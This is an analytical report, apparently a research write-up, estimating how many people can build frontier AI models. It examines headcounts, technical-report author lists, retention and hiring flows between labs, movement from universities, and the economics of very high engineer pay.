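Advertisements are also a poor guide to staffing at the frontier companies themselves. In March 2026, research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related jobs were the largest category at both (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none, and the most sought-after people may never answer one. One headhunter told 36Kr that recruitment sites list thousands of ordinary programmers but often fewer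 than ten people who work on large models.

### Public information about staff

A company's total headcount is no substitute for a count of these engineers, because companies organise themselves differently. Epoch AI, a research group with a database on AI companies, points out that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside Google DeepMind.

Zeki Data, a British firm that sells information about technical talent, gets closer to counting these engineers by looking at particular jobs. In August 2026 it was tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune. Zeki used public information to count research scientists, research engineers, machine learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It left out managers,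 executives, interns, and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs.

The count of 20,900 misses people with too little public information, as Nolan notes. It also leaves out managers, which may matter more, because someone who led three large training runs and then became a director isn't counted. But "member of technical staff" is such a loose title that the count must include many people who have never worked on a training run. The count also goes out of date quickly. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has roughly doubled every year since 2022, so it is odd that journalists were still writing "a few hundred" in 2026.

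Two of Zeki Data's press releases from April 2025 show how much the count depends on the definition. Zeki Data's *Frontier AI Moneyball reveals new generation of talent* (2025) compares the "top 2,000 individuals" behind the most powerful models outside China with 30,000 people with expertise in the same areas who had not worked on such models. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), published four weeks later, draws on the "top 800,000" people in AI. The firm has not publicly explained how it decides whom to include in each group, and the numbers are so round that they look more like cut-offs than counts.

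If Zeki's counts are right, the 30,000 people with related expertise outnumbered its frontier group 15 to 1. The larger group lacked experience with frontier models, either because no frontier company had picked them or because they had chosen other work.

### Names in technical reports

Technical reports often name the people who worked on a model, and some group them by job. The table shows five lists that do so in different ways.

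| Model and developer | People listed | How the report groups them |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2, SK Telecom | 43 | 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, 2 in computing infrastructure, 3 in business and compliance |
| Step-DeepResearch, StepFun | 67 | 25 in research and data, 19 in evaluation, 17 in infrastructure, 6 sponsors |
| Solar Open 2, Upstage | 52 | 39 core contributors, 13 others |
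| A.X K1, SK Telecom | 60 | 25 core contributors, 35 others |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek | Over 90 in research and engineering alone | Research and engineering, with data annotation listed separately |

The first two rows come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The other three come from *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025). All four developers are South Korean or Chinese, and none is as large as Google or OpenAI.

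Other author lists are longer but less informative. Moonshot AI's 2025 paper on Kimi K2 has well over a hundred authors, judging by the reference list in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which doesn't give their roles. Google's 2024 paper on Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models, has nearly 200, judging by the reference list in *DeepSeek-V4*. They include Demis Hassabis, who then ran all of Google DeepMind. Gemma 2 was far smaller than Kimi K2, so the length of a list may depend more on how generously a company gives credit than on how many people the work needed.

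Being on a list proves only that the company credited someone with a contribution. Eleven of the 13 additional contributors to Solar Open 2 work at universities, including New York University and Stanford, and A.X K2's list includes compliance staff. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists at least three people twice, as both core and general contributors. A list may also leave out people who did essential work on shared tools or who left before the report appeared.

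Adding up lists from different models counts many people twice. Of the 43 names on A.X K2's list, 35 had already appeared on A.X K1's. Together, the two lists have 103 entries but only 68 different people, assuming matching names belong to the same person. Moves between companies cause the same problem. According to Wallstreetcn, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 has since joined Moonshot and is listed as an author on its Kimi K3 report.

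The overlap at SK Telecom also suggests that few people gain their first experience on a company's second model. Of the 18 model engineers on A.X K2, 14 had been core contributors to A.X K1. It makes sense for the company to put its most experienced people on its next model, but it means the number of experienced people grows more slowly than the number of models.

DeepSeek's lists have grown quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 lists 40 researchers and engineers whose first names begin with A to H, and DeepSeek-V4 lists 50. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 83 names in the same range, so the number roughly doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. Some of the growth may come from new kinds of work, since the latest model also handles images. It still makes a fixed pool of a few hundred people harder to believe in, at least if the pool means everyone with hands-on experience.

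Leaders are much rarer than contributors. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually specific credits for who led each part of the work on a robotics model. One person led model training, another was the deputy for both data and training, and others led the architecture and the synthetic data. Building a frontier language model is a different kind of project, but a small group also makes the final decisions on large language-model projects.

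### From half a million to a few hundred

No source gives the number of people who have led a very large training run at a leading company, but the counts above allow a rough estimate.

CSET counts 519,000 people who build AI systems in the United States. Zeki's count of 20,900 is about 4% as large, but it isn't a subset of CSET's because it includes people in London and elsewhere outside the United States. Zeki also leaves out managers, whom CSET includes.

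If 200 people at each of Zeki's ten companies have worked on the company's main language model, about as many as are on the Gemma 2 author list, the total is 2,000, roughly a tenth of Zeki's count. Again the groups don't quite match, because author lists include some of the managers whom Zeki leaves out. Zeki's frontier group from 2025 also has 2,000 people, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because Zeki probably chose that number as a cut-off.

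Only some of these people train the model itself. Of the 43 people listed on A.X K2, 18 (42%) were model engineers. If the same share applied here, there would be about 840 model engineers. This is the weakest step in the estimate, because it applies one South Korean company's division of labour to much larger organisations.

The number of leaders depends on how many large runs there have been and how often the leaders change:

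$$L = c\,\ell\,\big[1 + (m-1)f\big]$$

Here $c$ is the number of companies, $\ell$ is the number of leaders on each run, $m$ is the number of large runs at each company, and $f$ is the fraction of leaders who are new each time. Take ten companies, each with six large runs over three years. Give each run four leaders, one each for pre-training, post-training, data and infrastructure, and assume that half are new each time. Then

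$$L = 10 \times 4 \times \big[1 + 5 \times 0.5\big] = 140$$

The estimate of 140 rests on guesses. If only the head of pre-training counts as a leader, it falls to 35. With eight leaders on each run, it rises to 280. If leaders change as rarely as SK Telecom's model engineers did, with 4 new people out of 18, it falls from 140 to about 85. People who led runs at two companies are counted twice, so the true number for these companies would be somewhat lower. Leaders at other developers would add to the total.

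The result is in the same range as the guesses by Rao and York, so the number of people who have led large runs is plausibly in the low hundreds. That figure would be wrong as a count of everyone who has worked on one.

### Why the estimates can all be true

CSET's estimate is about 3,700 times as large as the 140 in this example, and three restrictions account for the gap. Counting only research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies divides the estimate by about 25. Keeping only people who worked on a main language model divides it by about 10, and keeping only those who led a large run divides it by another 14. These restrictions are ordinary, like those that would narrow a count of everyone who works in construction to the few engineers who have designed a major suspension bridge.

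Some of the estimates conflict. Rao estimated a couple of hundred people worldwide and York estimated 200 in China alone, so if both meant the same skill at the same time, nearly everyone who had it would be in China. More likely, the number grew in the two years between their estimates, or one of them used a stricter standard. These guesses are too rough to show whether the world has 200 such people or 800.

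The size of $L$ matters less than the fact that it counts only people who have led a run. The formula includes the number of companies, runs and senior posts, and how often those posts change hands, but no measure of ability. $L$ would be the same if ten times as many people had the talent to lead a run. Similarly, only six people commanded Moon landings in the Apollo programme because there were only six landings, so we can infer little from that count about how many pilots could have done it.

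A small number of experienced leaders doesn't prove that few people could learn the job. Some of Zeki's 30,000 could presumably do it after a year or two at a frontier company, but nobody has tried this with enough of them to know how many. But the pool is small for a new lab that needs someone who has already done the job, and most of the people in it work for the lab's competitors.

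## Measuring how they are spread among companies

A new lab that wants someone who has already led a large run usually has to hire that person away from another employer. Its chances depend partly on how many such employers there are and how evenly the people are spread among them. Competition authorities often condense the employers' shares into one number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

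Here $s_i$ is employer $i$'s share of the people. The inverse, $1/H$, is easier to interpret because it is the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same concentration. If four companies each have a quarter of the people, $1/H$ is 4. If one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, it is about 1.4.

Companies' shares of research and engineering staff can change quickly. Nolan reports Zeki Data figures showing that this staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind since 2022. The figures don't include headcounts for each company, so suppose that DeepMind started with 1,000 of these people, OpenAI with 200 and Anthropic with 100. $1/H$ starts at 1.6. After three years at those growth rates it reaches 2.9, which is almost as even as three companies can be. After five years it falls to 2.5, because Anthropic has over half the people.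 In this example, the same growth rates first spread people more evenly and then concentrate them at a new leader, so a single year's shares are weak evidence of the trend.

The result also depends on which employers are counted. If a researcher leaves one of Zeki's ten companies to found a start-up, the industry gains an employer, but the researcher drops out of the total, and the ten can look either more or less concentrated. Shares also don't show whether anyone can be hired. A company might keep a steady 20% share for years with the same staff, or while half of them leave and are replaced.

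### Retention and flows in 2025

Retention is the share of people who are still at a company after a fixed time. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks public career profiles, gives the best-known figures. After two years, Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If the same proportion left each year, annual departures would be about 11% at Anthropic ($1-\sqrt{0.80}$), 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. SignalFire (2026) reports turnover of about 9% a year among engineers at twelve large technology companies, but that figure includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than recent hires.

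These figures describe an earlier period than their date suggests. The Anthropic employees counted joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was new and small, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) argues that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to judge.

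A company can also have good retention overall and still lose the people it most needs. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model had 14 authors, and TechRepublic reports that only three still worked there. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 have left the company. Those who stay may no longer do the same work. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other projects within a year. Anyone who moved but stayed at DeepMind would still count as retained.

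Noncompete clauses can also distort the figures. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), DeepMind reportedly uses them to bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while still paying their salaries. These researchers have stopped working on DeepMind's models but may still appear as employees in a database of public profiles.

Moves between pairs of companies show which ones are gaining engineers from the other. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Differences in company size can produce ratios like these. If one company has 1,000 engineers and another has 200, and 2% of each group moves to the other company, 20 people go one way and 4 go the other, a ratio of five to one even though both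 groups are equally likely to move. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team made some of the imbalance likely, but it doesn't explain whether it adjusted for size. The ratios also don't show how many engineers moved.

### How growth changes the arrivals-to-departures ratio

The arrivals-to-departures ratio is the number of people who join a company in a period divided by the number who leave. It is easy to mistake for a measure of how happy the staff are, but it depends heavily on growth. Suppose that in one year a company grows by a fraction $g$ and loses a fraction $d$ of the staff it had at the start. It has to replace everyone who left and also hire enough people to grow, so the ratio is

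$$R = \frac{g+d}{d} = 1 + \frac{g}{d}$$

If 10% of staff leave each year, a company growing by 152% has about 16 arrivals per departure, while one growing by 27% has fewer than four, even though employees are equally likely to leave either company. These figures ignore people who join and leave in the same year. If the 10% applies to average staff over the year, the ratios are just under 10 and about 3.4. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* notes that SignalFire itself has warned against expecting Meta and Google to grow as fast as younger companies.

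Zeki's ratios for 2025 were 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares three of these ratios with those that growth alone would produce. The last column shows the departure rate that would explain each ratio, calculated by rearranging the formula.

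| Company | Growth per year since 2022 | Ratio if 10% left each year | Zeki's ratio | Departure rate that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16 | 22 (2025) | 7% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 11 | 5.7 (2025) | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Anthropic seems to keep its people unusually well, but most of its lead over DeepMind comes from growth. OpenAI's ratio is nearly three times DeepMind's, though their departure rates may be similar. OpenAI's estimated departure rate is close to the 18% a year that SignalFire's retention figure suggests.

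The DeepMind row is the least reliable because it combines average growth over several years with the ratio for one quarter. DeepMind is still growing, since two people join for each one who leaves. But if it was growing by only 10% a year by 2026, that ratio would mean that just 10% of its staff were leaving each year. The ratio's fall from 12 to 2 could therefore reflect more departures, slower hiring or both.

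SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were hiring engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them. That is close to Zeki's figure for Meta but far below its figure for Anthropic. If 11% of Anthropic's staff left each year, as in SignalFire's retention data, a ratio of 3 would mean growth of about 22%, whereas Zeki has the company's research and engineering staff more than doubling annually. SignalFire counts software engineers of all kinds and Zeki leaves out interns, but neither difference obviously explains a gap that large, so ratios from different data providers shouldn't be compared.

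### Where DeepMind's people went

Three rivals took 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, according to Zeki. Anthropic took 25%, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Current and former staff also told Fortune about large pay offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Data on where people went can't show which of these mattered most.

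In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, while Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI had gained the most. DeepMind's share fell by over 60%, but if hiring in the region grew by 23% a year, the rate Zeki found for the whole sector, the number of people it hired there fell by only about 30%.

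At two arrivals per departure, DeepMind would have gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text), although Zeki also reports a net loss of this expertise. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, so about 31 would have joined for every 19 who left. They would still be a smaller share of DeepMind's staff than before. Their number would fall only if there were fewer than about 1.2 arrivals per departure.

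### From universities into companies

These flows cover people who already work in industry, many of whom came from universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that move. It links people who had published papers to US Census employment and earnings records, and follows 42,000 whose most common research field was AI or something close to it, from 2001 to 2021. Because the records come from employers, the study could follow people who had stopped publishing.

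The share of these AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Younger academics were the most likely to leave. After 2017, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for large, established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other firms stayed at 2.6%.

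Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as a concentration of talent in incumbents, which they define as firms that are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age during the period of the rise, so some of the increase may only be Google changing category. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count, and the data end before ChatGPT appeared. The study gives strong evidence of a move out of universities, but it can't show how people are spread among today's frontier companies.

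In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 computer science authors to online career profiles and looked at where those with PhDs worked three years after graduating. Between the 2005 and 2020 graduates, the share working at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track academic jobs fell from 26% to 15%. The share in any industry job rose from 39% to 53%. The six companies therefore went from about an eighth of industry placements to about a fifth, though most graduates who went into industry still worked elsewhere.

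In the same study, Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether companies respond to published work. A leading AI conference releases its referees' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so they could compare authors whose papers had similar scores but different outcomes. Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, so big companies are recruiting many researchers before they have had a university career.

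To see how output changes after a move, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went into industry with academics of the same age and field who changed universities that year. This is better than a comparison with people who stayed put, because everyone in both groups had chosen to move. They estimated the difference between the groups as a coefficient $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a percentage as follows:

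$$\text{change} = e^{\beta} - 1$$

Three years after the move, researchers had 65% fewer papers per year ($\beta$ = −1.04) and 530% more patents ($\beta$ = 1.84), though their chance of having any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop in papers. Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers published 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Those who joined the companies may have been publishing unusually fast beforehand to attract an offer, in which case the estimate overstates the loss.

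The departures have continued since these data end. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, an article by 张 based on reporting by The Information, names several professors who left in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to DeepMind in March on academic leave, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply and that most colleagues on leave would probably stay in industry because of the computing resources there. That would be consistent with the Census data, in which 70% stayed in industry.

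A list of names can't show how fast people are leaving, and some of the academics in the news don't train models. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Alexander Imas moved to Google and that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek moved to Anthropic. All three had published on the economics of advanced AI. Their moves show how broad the companies' interests have become, but they don't increase the number of people who can run a large training job.

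### Where the pool is

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, classified 1.6 million AI professionals from online profiles in September 2025. India has the most people in software and data jobs, while the United States has the most AI researchers and engineers, the group closest to frontier work. Germany has over 17,000 of these researchers and engineers, and the Netherlands has the most per head in the European Union. But the group includes anyone who works directly with deep learning, so most of its members have probably never worked on a frontier training run.

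The study found more AI workers moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in its data. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports a similar result from Zeki in 2025, that no more top AI talent was arriving in the United States than leaving. But net migration in a broad workforce could change without affecting the frontier companies.

Interface's data barely cover China, because few people there use the professional networks the data come from. They do show that the share of AI professionals in the United States who trained in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in about a year and a half. People may have gone home, or fewer may have arrived. The share would also have fallen this much if the number trained in China had stayed the same while the total workforce grew by 38%. Growth that large is conceivable, because people can enter the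 count by adding AI skills to their profiles.

Better-known researchers seem to have stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. But the study covers only people who had already settled in the United States, so it can't show whether fewer are arriving.

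Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to an analysis in The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Conference papers probably exaggerate this shift, since people publish much less after joining the big American companies. DeepSeek offers more direct evidence about frontier work. Hoover Institution (2026) traced 356 researchers named on the company's main papers and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. China can therefore produce people with frontier experience without first sending them to an American company, and a count of staff at Western companies would miss them.

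### Concentration or circulation?

Recent moves by well-known researchers have affected the number of employers differently. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* distinguishes such defections from the absorption of start-ups. Defections move experience from one frontier company to another without changing the number of employers.

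People who leave established AI companies to found new ones increase the number of employers. By early 2025, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati had a team of 60 at her start-up, Thinking Machines, including 20 from OpenAI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, and three senior colleagues left to start Discovery Loop.

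Some of these experiments end with a larger company hiring or rehiring the people, sometimes through a team hire, in which it recruits a start-up's key staff without buying the whole business. Google paid over $2 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up, Character.AI, and he left again less than two years later. Nvidia has hired Essential AI's team, including Ashish Vaswani, another of the transformer's inventors. Barret Zoph went from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI in January 2026 and had left again by June.

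The evidence suggests that engineers have become concentrated in industry at the expense of universities, and that they move between companies within it. DeepMind has lost its dominance in Europe, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and a group of start-ups now compete for people who would once have had few places to go. But the number of main employers is still small, since three rivals took most of the people who left DeepMind. Engineers could also become more concentrated again if Anthropic keeps growing faster than the others and losing few people. A new lab would then find more and more of its candidates at the company they are least likely to leave.

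## What pay does and does not show

Since 2025, the press has reported offers of hundreds of millions of dollars to frontier AI engineers. Pay depends on demand as well as supply, so these offers don't prove that the skill is extremely rare. An employer whose budget has doubled may pay twice as much for the same engineer, even if there are more engineers to choose from than before.

High pay is better evidence of scarcity when it lasts. Normally it attracts newcomers, who compete for the jobs and bring pay down. If it stays high for years in work that many people would like to do, something is keeping them out. AI pay has stayed high for at least a decade. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts DeepMind's staffing costs at about $345,000 per employee in 2014, top pay in the field at about $500,000 in 2017, and packages for top-level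 engineers at over $700,000 around 2023. Newcomers may lack the ability or the computing clusters to practise on, and pay alone can't show which.

### The value of a small improvement

The usual argument for very high pay starts from the compute budget. Suppose a company spends $C$ a year on compute, and an engineer makes that compute more productive by a fraction $g$. The company gets results that would otherwise have cost it $(1+g)C$, so the engineer is worth about

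$$V = gC$$

a year. With a budget of $20 billion and an improvement of 1%, that comes to $200 million. Andrew Ng (2025), in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, argues along these lines. Ng, who led Google's early deep learning team, thinks a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can sensibly spend a tenth as much on the people who use them.

An engineer's value to a company can rise with the company's spending, even if the engineer becomes no more skilled and no harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. An engineer who could improve the company's use of compute by 1% was therefore worth about $4 million a year in 2023 and almost $400 million a year in 2026.

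It also assumes that the improvement applies to the whole budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $2.7 billion on running models for customers. A better training method might not affect that part, in which case a 1% gain would be worth $41 million instead of $68 million. Final training runs use a small fraction of research compute, so engineers add much of their value by knowing which experiments to skip.

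The bigger correction is that an employer should pay extra only for the difference between this engineer and the next best one it could hire. If the alternative would bring an improvement of $g'$ for pay of $w'$, the most it should offer is

$$B = w' + C\,(g - g')$$

In the example of the $20 billion budget, if the next best candidate would bring an improvement of 0.8% and accept $5 million, the better engineer is worth at most $45 million a year to the employer, not $200 million. If the two are equally good, the premium disappears, however valuable the work. ByteDance seems to have arranged for substitutes in advance. An employee told 36Kr, in the article that Wallstreetcn republished, that the company deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other.

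Even $B$ is only an upper limit on pay. An engineer earns close to $B$ if a second employer can make almost as much use of the same skills. Otherwise, the first employer can pay much less and keep the difference. High pay therefore depends on competition between employers as well as a shortage of candidates.

Nobody can measure $g$ reliably for one person, because it depends partly on who else is on the team. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a start-up, told Reuters that labs pay a lot for expertise that complements what they already have. Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose five people produce an improvement worth $200 million, and all five were needed. Each can truthfully claim they were worth $200 million, but paying all five on that basis would cost $1 billion. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, argue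 that scientific institutions should build collaborative structures instead of competing for star researchers.

Employers who have to guess $g$ will sometimes guess too high, and the one with the most optimistic guess tends to win the bidding. The highest offers are therefore likely to overstate what engineers are worth, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

### Why small differences can bring large rewards

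The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how people who are only slightly better than their colleagues can earn many times as much. This requires that one person's work reach a very large market, as a hit song does but a plumber's repair doesn't. It also requires that a larger quantity of lesser work be a poor substitute, just as two average sprinters can't replace a fast one. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies this theory to frontier AI companies.

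AI research seems to meet the first condition easily, since nearly a billion people use ChatGPT and the same few models serve all of them. To support the second, Epoch AI imagines a lab with room for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all reach the same two insights.

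Pay can depart far from ability, as some invented prices show. Suppose each insight is worth $50 million to a lab, and plenty of very good researchers will work for $1 million. If two labs compete for the only superstar, who produces three insights to a colleague's two, bidding could reach $51 million, which is the ordinary wage plus the value of the third insight. The superstar would then earn 51 times as much as a colleague for producing one and a half times as much.

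The example assumes that the very good researchers all have the same insights. If they had different hunches, a lab could hire several of them for a few million dollars and probably still get the third insight. Whether several researchers can replace one superstar probably depends on the job. Building evaluations is easy to divide among people, but only a few people can make the final choices for a large training run. Epoch AI also notes that an additional superstar would add less if there were already many.

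If the theory is right, a huge pay gap is evidence that employers see few people at the very top. It is only weak evidence that those people are vastly better than their colleagues, and it doesn't show that their colleagues are scarce.

### Meta's offers in 2025

Model trainers were already highly paid before Meta began its best-known hiring campaign. Ng estimates that many of them earn $5 million to $10 million a year. In July 2025 Meta set out to recruit from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

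Meta and its rivals agree that Meta made very large offers, but they disagree about the most famous figure. Sam Altman said publicly that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports two responses. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and thought them fairly cheap given the value that companies create. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. According to Pin, a recruiting company, a researcher named in the press also denied receiving that amount. A total of $100 million spread over several years would fit what Mann and Stone said, but not Altman's claim about signing bonuses. Nobody has established that Meta paid a signing bonus of that size.

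The press has reported larger totals. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* gives a maximum of $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, received a package from Meta worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Apple declined to match it, perhaps because it had less use for Pang's skills than Meta did. The formula would predict this for a company with a smaller compute budget.

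The largest figure concerns Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tulloch turned down a package from Meta that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. The terms Tulloch eventually accepted may have been different.

Headline pay totals can overstate what an employer spends on new work. Part of Meta's offers replaced stock that recruits would lose by leaving their old employers. Someone who gives up $80 million of stock for a $100 million package gains only $20 million from the move. People who leave early also usually lose the part of the package that depends on staying. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that one researcher left Meta in September 2026, only a year after being hired on a package reportedly worth over $1 billion.

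High offers did not guarantee a larger team. Seerning cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

### Pay in 2026

Company accounts are more reliable than leaked offers, though they cover everyone on the payroll. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives an average staff cost of $106,920 per person per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. The quarter's total was $1.7 billion for 5,300 employees, and IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) reports that $1.1 billion of it was stock.

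OpenAI's British subsidiary paid even more per head. Its 2025 accounts, which the Guardian reported and IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) summarises, show £87 million in wages and £168 million in stock for 110 people. The average was £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million a year earlier. Researchers are the best paid, but the office also employs sales and policy staff, so the average can hide wide differences. If ten researchers had received £15 million each, the other hundred employees would have averaged about £1 million.

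Cash salaries vary much less than total pay. Average base pay in visa filings from early 2025 was about $292,000 at OpenAI, $388,000 at Anthropic and $463,000 at Thinking Machines, according to Pin. Most of the difference between an ordinary package and a widely reported one therefore comes from stock and bonuses.

The table shows pay by seniority. The American figures are Epoch AI's rough estimates, and the Chinese figures come from 36Kr's interviews with headhunters and employees, converted at 6.66 yuan to the dollar.

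| Group | Approximate pay |
|---|---|
| **United States** | |
| Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic | $350,000 a year |
| Most researchers at frontier companies | Around $1 million a year |
| Superstars | Over $30 million a year |
| **China** | |
| Doctoral interns in core teams at the largest companies | 5,000–6,000 yuan a day ($750–900) |
| Ordinary researchers | 2–3 million yuan a year ($300,000–450,000) |
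| Top new graduates, a few dozen per company | 5 million yuan a year or more ($750,000) |
| Well-known researchers, 10 to 20 per large company | Over 10 million yuan a year ($1.5 million) |
| The top few people in each company's model team | Over 100 million yuan a year ($15 million) |

Chinese pay seems to vary a lot between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior DeepSeek researchers' pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, about half what their American counterparts earn after adjusting for living costs. Seerning repeats a headhunter's claim that the best new doctoral graduates can get 8 or 9 million yuan, but warns that no company has confirmed it.

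The lower rows for China are in some ways better evidence of scarcity than the top ones. One researcher told 36Kr that an ordinary colleague would now expect at least 2 million yuan, up from 1 million the year before. A rise in ordinary researchers' pay affects many people, so it is hard to attribute to a bidding war over one celebrity. It doesn't prove that the supply of researchers shrank, because Chinese developers had also raised a lot of money.

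New graduates haven't led large training runs, so their high pay can't be a reward for that experience. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. Among advertisements that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. The companies are presumably paying for promise and competing for students who they expect will gain experience at the companies' expense.

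### Staff and compute as shares of cost

Research staff accounted for a large part, but less than half, of the estimated cost of developing four well-known AI models from 2020 to 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, and computing hardware 47% to 64%. When stock is excluded from their pay, the staff share is 19% to 33%.

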